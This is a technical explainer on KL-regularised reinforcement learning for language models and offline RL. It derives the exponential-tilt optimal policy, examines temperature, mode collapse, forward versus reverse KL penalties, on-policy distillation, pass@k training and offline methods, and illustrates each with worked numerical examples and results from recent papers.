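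In continuous time with Gaussian noise, the same KL penalty becomes the square of the control force divided by twice the noise variance. The penalty for a given force is therefore smaller in a noisier system, where large movements are more likely even without control. Kappen had studied this case in 2005 as path integral control, and roboticists later applied it to a walking robot dog.

By 2017 Schulman and colleagues were subtracting β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference distribution from the reward at every step, as language-model training now does. They showed that, under this objective, algorithms that adjust the policy directly and algorithms that learn action values perform equivalent updates. As with an entropy bonus, rescaling the rewards can have the same effect as changing β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

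### Any penalty implies a reference

The identity also runs backwards. Methods for offline learning often subtract a penalty p(s, a) from the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly, without mentioning a reference. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, prove that any such penalty, combined with an entropy bonus at temperature 1, amounts to a KL penalty towards the policy

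π_p(a | s) = exp(−p(s, a) − Z(s))

where Z(s) = log Σ exp(−p(s, a)) makes the probabilities sum to one. (This Z is already a logarithm.) The proof substitutes log π_p = −p − Z into the KL divergence:

E[Q] − KL(π || π_p) = E[Q − p] + H(π) − Z(s)

Z(s) does not depend on the policy's choice in state s, so it does not affect that choice. It can affect earlier choices, so Goo and Niekum let a learner drop it from the value estimates only if it is nearly the same in all states. Suppose both actions carry a penalty of 2 in one state and no penalty in another. The implied reference is uniform in both states, so a KL penalty does not favour either one, but a learner that subtracts the penalty p and ignores Z will avoid the first.

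At other temperatures, the implied reference is proportional to exp(−p/β), so the same penalties imply a different reference when β changes. The penalties in the running example are 0.01, 0.24 and 0.46. If a developer keeps them but halves β to 0.05, the implied reference probabilities become about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001, because the weaker entropy bonus gives the policy less reward for spreading out its probability.

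The theorem lets us compare penalties by the behaviour each would favour if all rewards were equal. A penalty of −log of the behaviour policy favours the behaviour policy itself, including its frequent mistakes. Goo and Niekum propose a penalty of zero for any action whose behaviour probability is at least some threshold and an infinite penalty otherwise, which favours a uniform choice among the supported actions. In the running example, a threshold of 0.05 would treat A and B alike and rule out C. Goo and Niekum argue that this suits data in which good actions are rare, because frequency no longer counts in an action's favour. Some other penalties in their comparison depend on the current policy or its value estimates, so the reference distribution they imply changes during training.

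### Actions with zero reference probability

As π_ref(a) approaches 0, its logarithm goes to negative infinity. If the reference never gives answer D, a policy that gives D even once in a million times has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, and no finite reward can offset it. KL control uses this deliberately. Kappen and colleagues assign zero passive probability to physically impossible moves, such as taking a block from an empty stack. Todorov (2014) makes the same rule part of the problem, and *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies KL control to planning in the brain, also requires the policy to be zero wherever the default policy is.

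A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the penalty for any token is finite. At β = 0.1, a token with a reference probability of one in a billion receives a penalty of 2.07 before the entropy bonus. This is larger than any reward between 0 and 1, but rewards on a scale of 0 to 100 could easily outweigh it.

Training may never find a response even if the penalty on it is finite. Most methods learn from responses that the current policy generates, and a response with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly never be sampled. In practice, the starting model therefore rules out many responses that the objective would allow.

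### An entropy bonus and a KL penalty together

Some objectives contain both terms. In Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, one model learns to insert subtle errors into mathematical solutions while another learns to detect them. Both pay a KL penalty for leaving their pretrained starting points and receive a separate entropy bonus. With weight β on the penalty and α on the bonus, the identity merges the terms:

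E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) + α H(π) = E[r + β log π_ref] + (α + β) H(π)

The right-hand side is a maximum-entropy problem with temperature α + β. Its solution is the exponential of the reshaped reward divided by that temperature, and then normalised:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(a)/(α+β))

The entropy bonus therefore raises the temperature and flattens the reference by taking its probabilities to a power below 1. With α = β = 0.1 the power is one half, and the reference in the running example changes from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Answers B and C have equal rewards, so the odds between them depend only on the reference and fall from 9:1 to 3:1.

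Juneja and colleagues justify the entropy and KL terms on grounds of stability. Either term alone makes a player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, which supports their proof that training converges. Using both also flattens the reference distribution, so it has less influence on the policy. A developer who wants the extra randomness without this flattening should raise the KL weight β instead.

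### When the teacher's log-probability is the whole reward

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token by its log-probability. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, write this as a maximum-entropy problem in which log π_teacher is the entire reward. In the notation used so far, r is zero, β is 1 and the teacher is the reference, which leaves

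E[log π_teacher] + H(π) = −KL(π || π_teacher)

The best student is an exact copy of the teacher. This again requires the entropy bonus, because without it the best student would always give the teacher's most probable response.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that the method can be a one-line change to code that already has a KL penalty, because it only requires replacing the reference model with the teacher. In one of its examples, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

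Feedback on every token reduces the compute that training needs. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Cui and colleagues report that DeepSeek and the developers of Kimi have since adopted on-policy distillation.

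A third model can enter the calculation without changing it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract log π_ref, where π_ref may now be any model:

−KL(π || π_teacher) = E[log (π_teacher / π_ref)] − KL(π || π_ref)

Distillation is thus KL-regularised reinforcement learning with log(π_teacher/π_ref) as the reward and β = 1. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *An RL View of OPD* that this restatement is exact and adds no new regularisation. The restatement requires the teacher and the reference to give positive probability to every token the student might generate.

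At β = 1 the choice of π_ref makes no difference. It begins to matter when the reward has a weight λ other than 1, which is the same as setting β to 1/λ. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives the resulting target as

log π = λ log π_teacher + (1 − λ) log π_ref − log Z

where Z normalises the probabilities. Suppose the reference in the running example has a teacher that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At λ = 0.5 the target lies between the two models, at about 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. At λ = 2 it goes past the teacher, to about 0.09, 0.58 and 0.33. Answer C gains the most in proportion because the teacher had already raised it tenfold.

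Yang and colleagues tested this extrapolation by training copies of one 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics and programming, then distilling them back into the original. With λ above 1, the combined student beat each specialist in its own field, and no other method they tried did. Extrapolation relies on the teacher's changes being improvements worth taking further. The size of the step is also hard to judge from λ alone, because the distance from the teacher depends on how large the log-ratios are (*$D^2$-OPD*, 2026).

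Cui and colleagues found a counterexample to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and the training loss converged smoothly. But by the end, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none for the teacher. Accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. When the teacher was instead a further-trained version of the student's starting model, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition.

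The identity does not rule out such a collapse, because training does not minimise the full divergence between responses. Common implementations use a discount factor of zero, so each token is scored only on its own log-ratio and not on its effect on later tokens. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, more repetition is probably a likely continuation under the teacher too, so the student receives little penalty for continuing. The teacher almost never writes such a text, but the score for each token takes the preceding text as given. Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but trained only on responses that did not reach the length limit, which reduced the repetition and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points.

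## Which policy is optimal, and what does the temperature do to it?

For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The exponential raises an answer's reference probability more when its reward is higher, and the partition function Z makes the results sum to one. This policy is an exponential tilt of the reference. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, and it applies to each prompt separately, with a different Z for each.

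The formula predates chatbot fine-tuning. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) used it, under the name "exponentiated payoff distribution", to connect supervised training with reinforcement learning.

### Completing the divergence

The proof gathers every logarithm in the objective into one KL divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, begin by taking out a factor of −β:

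E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

From the formula for π*, log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β equals log π*(y) + log Z. Substituting this gives

E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

As in the backward recursion, the divergence is the only term on the right that depends on the policy, so π* is the unique optimum, with objective value β log Z. Any other policy has an objective value lower by β times its divergence from π*.

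In the running example, the reference gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. At β = 0.1 the best attainable value is 0.770. The policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 scored 0.656. Its divergence from π* is 1.13, and multiplying this by β gives the shortfall of about 0.11.

For a sequence of decisions, the same calculation applies at each step, with the action value Q in place of the reward. The soft value becomes V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), so β log Z is the soft value of a one-step problem. In text generation, the optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(ΔV/β), where ΔV is the change in soft value from adding that token. For example, if A starts with "Yes" while B and C start with "No", then at β = 0.1, writing "No" raises the soft value from 0.770 to 1. The multiplier is exp(0.230/0.1),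 or about 10, which raises the probability of "No" from 0.1 to nearly 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues also conclude from the proof that training amounts to matching the policy to π*, since β log Z is constant and the gradient of the objective is therefore −β times the gradient of KL(π || π*). Textbooks often describe minimising a reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that the fitted distribution covers one peak of the target and misses the others. This happens when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A model that can represent the whole target does not have this limitation, so the shape of π* matters.

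### High and low temperatures

The table gives the optimal policy for the running example at five temperatures.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.773 | 0.086 | 0.858 | 1.584 | 0.462 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.9996 | 2.298 | 0.770 |
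| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 2.303 | 0.977 |

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the optimal policy is close to the reference and its value is close to the reference's average reward, 0.1. As β approaches zero, the probability of every answer with less than the highest reward approaches zero, and the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on the highest reward. Here, the reference probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 are rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence approaches −log 0.10 = 2.303, where 0.10 is the reference's total probability of a correct answer. If only one answer has the highest reward, the limit is a deterministic policy.

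Even a very small penalty changes which policies are optimal. At β = 0, any policy that gives only B and C is optimal, even if it never gives one of them. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the reference's proportions. But when β is very small, the objective values of these policies differ very little, so training may take a long time to reach those proportions.

### Limiting the divergence directly

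Developers can also set a limit ε and look for the policy with the highest expected reward subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ ε. The standard method attaches a multiplier to the constraint and maximises

E[r] − β [KL(π || π_ref) − ε]

For a fixed β, the added βε is constant, so the best policy is again π*. We then choose β so that the divergence of π* equals the limit ε. This π* solves the constrained problem, because any other policy within the limit has a penalised score and a penalty no higher than those of π*, so their sum, the expected reward, is no higher either.

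Unless all the reference's answers have the same reward, lowering β always increases the divergence of π*, so each limit on the divergence below the maximum corresponds to one temperature. In the running example, a limit of 1 nat corresponds to β of about 0.33 and a 69% chance of a correct answer. The temperature is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises with the limit, so at β = 0.33, raising the limit by 0.01 nats raises that reward by about 0.0033. Above 2.303 nats the limit has no effect, because the policy can already answer correctly every time.

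If the limit applies to the average divergence over all prompts, the same temperature β applies to every prompt, and the policy moves furthest from the reference on the prompts where divergence gains the most reward. If each prompt has its own limit, each generally needs its own β.

### The scale of the reward

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change the policy, because it multiplies Z and every answer's weight by the same factor.

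Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the KL penalty is not divided too, the effective temperature for the prompt is β times the standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model answers a prompt correctly half the time and about 0.1 when it does so 99% of the time. The same β then restrains the policy about a fifth as much on the easier prompt.

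### The ratio rule

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Under the optimal policy, the odds between two answers are their reference odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues use this rule to explain why reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied.

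One cause is that equal rewards preserve the reference odds. B and C both score 1, so lowering β makes both more probable relative to A, but B remains nine times as probable as C at every temperature in the table. Verifiable rewards often give every correct answer a score of 1. An unusual correct solution then stays as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was under the reference.

The other cause is that differences in reward affect probability exponentially. If two answers are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable. A learned reward model will almost always give two good responses slightly different scores, so at this temperature one of them ends up with almost no probability, even if the difference is noise.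 The optimal policy under an entropy bonus is just as sensitive to reward differences.

When one answer has the higher reward and another the higher reference probability, the temperature decides between them. They are equally probable at

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem with 100 possible tokens. Of the two good tokens, one had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had reward 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy's preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. In training, the policy favoured the token with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

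Juneja and colleagues use the same formula to prove that KL regularisation prevents collapse, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They show that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. The proof is correct, but it places no useful lower bound on that probability. In the running example at β = 0.01, answer A still has positive probability, but too little to be sampled in practice.

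### Losing diversity on the way to the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They repeated the training with various temperatures and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the trained model gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

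The ratio rule explains why training did not make the two numbers equally common, but it only partly explains this result. At the optimum, 2 should be as common relative to 1 as it was in the original model. Unless the original model almost never wrote 2, the training process must have made 2 disappear.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could cause it. They consider a policy with one adjustable number per outcome, trained by following the exact gradient of expected reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average, then

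rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

B and C have equal rewards, so a is the same for both, but B is more probable and therefore gains faster. Solving the equation for the running example gives odds of B over C that start at 9:1, reach about 90:1 when the probability of A has fallen to 7%, and reach about 240:1 when it has fallen to 1%.

Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, but their equation covers only the reward. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 9:1, so a policy that converged would recover them. This pull is proportional to β and weakens as C becomes rare, so when β is small, training may stop long before the odds recover. The equation is also only a guide to how a real language model behaves, because such a model has no separate adjustable number for each response.

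### Rewarding rare good answers

Both research groups respond by changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes a batch of responses and a threshold for what counts as good, and chooses as an anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, while each good response y receives

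r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The addition cancels the log-reference term, so all good responses have the same probability under the optimal policy. In the running example at β = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the reward for C rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 9 = 1.22. The optimal policy then gives B and C a probability of almost exactly 0.5 each.

In the task with two numbers, MARA kept both in use, and many runs produced them almost equally often while still learning the format. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English chat prompts with a learned reward model. To test it, they generated 10 responses to each new prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, the similar method they added MARA to.

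| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of response, out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA achieved the highest rewards, but the evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version is not clearly better than ordinary training. All the trained models had lower semantic diversity (how far apart the responses are in meaning) than the base model.

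The third test was drug design, where a model has to propose many different molecules that should bind to a target protein and be possible to synthesise. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80 in one task, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. MARA's molecules were less varied in structure by one measure of how many distinct regions they cover, scoring 59 to REINVENT's 67. MARA's lead in the number of molecules depended on a setting that scales the reward. In a harder task with a threshold of 0.85, MARA led by 1,235 to 1,098 at one value of this setting, but REINVENT led by 1,488 to 1,404 at another.

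MARA depends on the reward being accurate. For responses above the threshold, it removes the penalty for being unlike the reference, which would otherwise make a strange response less likely when a flawed reward model scores it highly. MARA can also favour long responses, because a long response usually has a much lower reference probability than a short one and so receives a larger addition to its reward.

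Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which in practice they estimate from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the running example, these probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Adding a KL penalty moves the policy towards the reference. Unlike the exponential tilt, the reward-proportional target changes if the designer adds a constant to every reward. Adding 1 to all three rewards would raise A's probability from 0 to 0.2.

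Sinha, Elango and Liu tested the method on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO concentrated on one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In drug design, they report that the method found 7,371 molecules above the 0.80 threshold and 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 5,695 and 418 for REINVENT. We can't use these figures to rank the method against MARA, because REINVENT's own results differ greatly between the two papers. In the tests by GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT found 1,614 molecules above 0.85.

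### Optima under a forward KL penalty

Replacing the penalty with the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), gives a different optimum. A small increase in an answer's probability adds its reward r(y) and reduces the penalty at a rate of βπ_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum, the sum of these two gains must be the same for every answer, or moving probability between answers would still help. Calling the shared value λ and solving for π gives

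π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one such λ exists, provided that the reference gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward.

In the running example, λ is 1.316 at β = 1 and 1.011 at β = 0.1.

| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
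| 1 | Forward KL | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.089 | 0.820 | 0.091 |

B remains nine times as probable as C because answers with equal rewards have the same denominator. The forward penalty therefore does not raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. At low temperatures, it mainly preserves answers with lower rewards. The probability of A falls roughly in proportion to β, instead of exponentially in 1/β.

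This makes the policy much less sensitive to small reward differences. For two answers equally probable under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 200:1 under the forward penalty and 10⁴³:1 under the reverse one. With the forward penalty, a few thousand sampled responses would still include the slightly worse answer. The disadvantage is that clearly wrong answers also persist.

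The two penalties also differ when the reference gives an answer zero probability. Under the reverse KL, the optimal policy must also give that answer zero probability, but the forward KL has no term that penalises it. For example, if a fourth answer, D, has reward 2 and reference probability 0, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.945.

In the published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings both forward and reverse KL penalties tend to concentrate the policy on a single high-reward region. The forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" because a simple distribution fitted with it spreads out to cover every peak of the target. They show that this intuition does not carry over to a forward KL penalty because, apart from trivial cases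 such as a constant reward, the gradient of the penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target.

Li et al. (2026, *The Choice of Divergence*) are more optimistic about other divergences. They penalised departure from the initial policy with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. In experiments on mathematics and writing database queries, both the success rate of single attempts and the chance of at least one success in several attempts improved. The models also kept more of their skills in other areas. The training uses samples from the initial policy, a method they compare to rehearsal.

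These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A forward penalty can preserve a skill that the reward does not measure, or keep alternative approaches available, without making two correct answers to the same prompt equally common. It may also reduce accuracy, since *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found reverse KL better for mathematics on one small model. The penalty's name can also be misleading, because the usual estimate of the reverse KL in GRPO produces gradients of the forward KL, according to *EMA Policy Gradient*.

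### Training for success in several attempts

Users who can check answers may need only one of several attempts to succeed. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy when pass@k replaces expected reward in the KL-regularised objective. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. This factor is the same for every correct response to a prompt, so the optimum is still an exponential tilt, with the temperature

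β_eff = β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)]

where p* is the optimal policy's success probability on that prompt. The definition is circular because p* depends on β_eff, but it leads to one equation in p*:

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β log [odds of success under π* / odds of success under π_ref]

As p* rises, the left side falls or stays constant while the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. For k = 1 the temperature is β, as before. With β = 0.5, the results are:

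| Success rate of the reference | Optimum for k = 1 | Optimum for k = 4 | Effective temperature for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.899 | 0.985 | 0.900 | 125 |

Training for four attempts hardly changes the policy on an easy prompt, where one of the four would almost certainly succeed anyway, and changes it much more on a very hard one. This training does not spread probability among different correct answers to the same prompt. In the middle row, which corresponds to the running example, B is still nine times as probable as C.

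The equivalence lets developers train for pass@k with methods designed for single attempts. Matrenok and colleagues do this with @k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization (KAPPO). Before training, KAPPO samples 30 responses to each prompt from the reference to estimate the success rate. It then solves for p* and either sets the temperature to β_eff or multiplies the reward by k(1 − p*)^(k−1). With standard GRPO, the multiplier has to be applied after the division by the group's standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel it.

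Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 were trained on the MATH problem set and tested on the 2026 AIME, a harder competition. With k = 1, the improvement over the starting model shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually produced a smaller gain on single attempts but better results with many attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed and the objective was the best score among k attempts.

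If the reference sometimes succeeds on a prompt and sometimes fails, p* is higher than the reference's success rate for every k, so the exact optimum should improve pass@k however many attempts are allowed. If ordinary training loses its advantage over many attempts, the cause must therefore be incomplete training or the effect of learning on some prompts on performance on others. Incomplete training is likely here. For KAPPO's main mathematics runs, the researchers tried temperatures between 0.00025 and 0.001. At any of these, the k = 4 optimum would solve at least 88% of attempts at a training problem that the reference solves 1% of the time. KAPPO may therefore help more by directing limited training towards harder problems than by changing the final target.

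Matrenok and colleagues also compared KAPPO with PKPO, which optimises pass@k directly and needs at least k new responses per prompt at every step. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved on the hardest level of MATH. The same problems were also used to select the models.

| Model | Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | None | 37.4 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
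| OLMo 3 7B | KAPPO, k = 4 | 64.5 | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | PKPO, k = 4 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 23.9 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | KAPPO, k = 2 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | KAPPO, k = 4 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | PKPO, k = 4 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 89.2 |

At k = 4, KAPPO nearly matched PKPO with 128,000 new responses over 1,000 steps, while PKPO used 512,000. Sampling from the reference beforehand took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. A larger k did not always improve results over many attempts. Qwen3-4B did slightly better over 16 attempts after training with k = 2 than with k = 4.

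The estimate from 30 samples is least reliable on the hardest problems. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, 30 samples contain no success 74% of the time. At β = 0.1 and k = 4, KAPPO multiplies the reward by 4 if none of the samples succeeds and by about 0.36 if one does, so a single success can change the emphasis on a hard problem more than tenfold.

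## How does offline reinforcement learning use the objective?

In offline reinforcement learning, the reference is the behaviour policy, and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to actions whose results are in the dataset.

### Extrapolation error

Each record in a typical dataset contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Many algorithms learn action values by moving the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

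r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, explain how it goes wrong offline. The action a comes from the dataset, but a′ may be an action that nobody took in that state. If the network overestimates the value of a′, the maximum selects the overestimate and the target passes it on to Q(s, a). That value then enters the targets for earlier states, so the error spreads. This is extrapolation error.

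In the hospital example, the target for an earlier decision, such as admitting the patient, uses the estimate of 0.9 for the untested double dose instead of the recorded dose's 0.7. This happens even if the records of admissions are plentiful and accurate.

This can happen even if the estimates are correct on average. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.7, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then 0.85 on average. If the same thing happens at every step and γ is 0.99, the overestimates add up to about 15.

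### Penalising the next action

Adding the log-reference term to the reward in each record does not help. The recorded action came from the behaviour policy, so its reference probability is usually high and the penalty is small. The penalty on the double dose never applies, because no record contains that action. Rezaeifar and colleagues make this point about any penalty on unfamiliar actions, and conclude that the penalty must apply to a′, the action whose estimated value enters the target. If the learner could compute the value of every action exactly, the two placements would lead to the same policies. They differ offline because the learner trains only on recorded actions.

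Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of applying the penalty in a framework they call BRAC. Both versions update the policy to maximise

E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π(· | s) || π_ref(· | s))

where π_ref is a model of the behaviour policy fitted to the dataset. In the version called value penalty, the target for Q also includes the penalty in the next state:

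r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − β KL(π(· | s′) || π_ref(· | s′))]

Here a′ is a sample from the current policy. The version called policy regularisation leaves the KL term out of this target, so Q estimates ordinary future reward.

With a value penalty, Q includes all later penalties, so the policy avoids states where it would have to depart from the data to do well. This is the full KL-regularised objective for a sequence of decisions. With policy regularisation, the policy accounts for only the current decision's penalty when it chooses an action. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often between two actions. One leads to the three-answer question of the running example, and the other leads to a state where the behaviour policy always earns 0.9. At β = 0.1, the best policy on the question earns almost 1, or 0.770 after the KL penalty. With a value penalty, the learner compares 0.770 with 0.9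 and chooses the question 21% of the time, while with policy regularisation it compares 1 with 0.9 and chooses the question 73% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots, using five datasets per robot, each with a million transitions. They collected the data with partly trained policies, usually with added noise. The value penalty performed slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. KL did about as well as the other divergences they tried, and a fixed penalty weight did modestly better than one adjusted during training. Soft Actor-Critic, which has an entropy bonus but no behaviour reference, worked on only one of the four robots.

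These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later methods use more flexible policies and harder tests, but the study's warning about tuning still applies. Wu and colleagues found that reusing the settings chosen for another divergence made KL look worse than it was. They chose the learning rate and penalty weight by running the trained policies in the simulator, which an offline learner cannot do. The learned Q-values could not replace these runs because they did not reliably indicate which policies performed well.

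### Imitating the better actions

Advantage-weighted regression avoids evaluating unseen actions when it updates the policy. It starts from the exponential tilt, π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)/Z(s), and trains a network π_θ to match it. Minimising KL(π* || π_θ) means maximising the average of log π_θ(a | s) over actions drawn from π*. The dataset contains actions drawn from π_ref instead, but weighting them corrects for the difference:

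E over π* of [log π_θ(a | s)] = E over π_ref of [exp(Q(s, a)/β)/Z(s) × log π_θ(a | s)]

The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the state's value. Replacing Q with A multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor, which does not change the best policy there. Dropping Z(s) has no effect on it either, for the same reason. Training therefore maximises the dataset average of

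exp(A(s, a)/β) × log π_θ(a | s)

This is ordinary imitation learning with a weight on each record. The formula omits the behaviour probabilities because the frequency of each action in the dataset takes their place.

Suppose a hospital has 100 records of similar patients on three doses. The average estimated value is 0.59, and β is 0.1.

| Dose | Records | Q | Advantage | Weight | Probability under the new policy |
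|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| High | 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 8.17 | 0.42 |

Each dose's probability is its number of records times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all three doses. The new policy's average estimated value is 0.72. A double dose that never appears in the records has no effect on the update, however high its estimated value.

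The estimates of Q also have to avoid unseen actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which replaces the maximum in the target with a state value V(s′), fitted only to the values of recorded actions. The fit penalises V more for being below a recorded action's value than for being above it. With equal penalties, V in the table would be the average, 0.59. If being too low is penalised nine times as heavily as being too high, V is 0.69. As this ratio increases, V approaches 0.8, the value of the best recorded dose.

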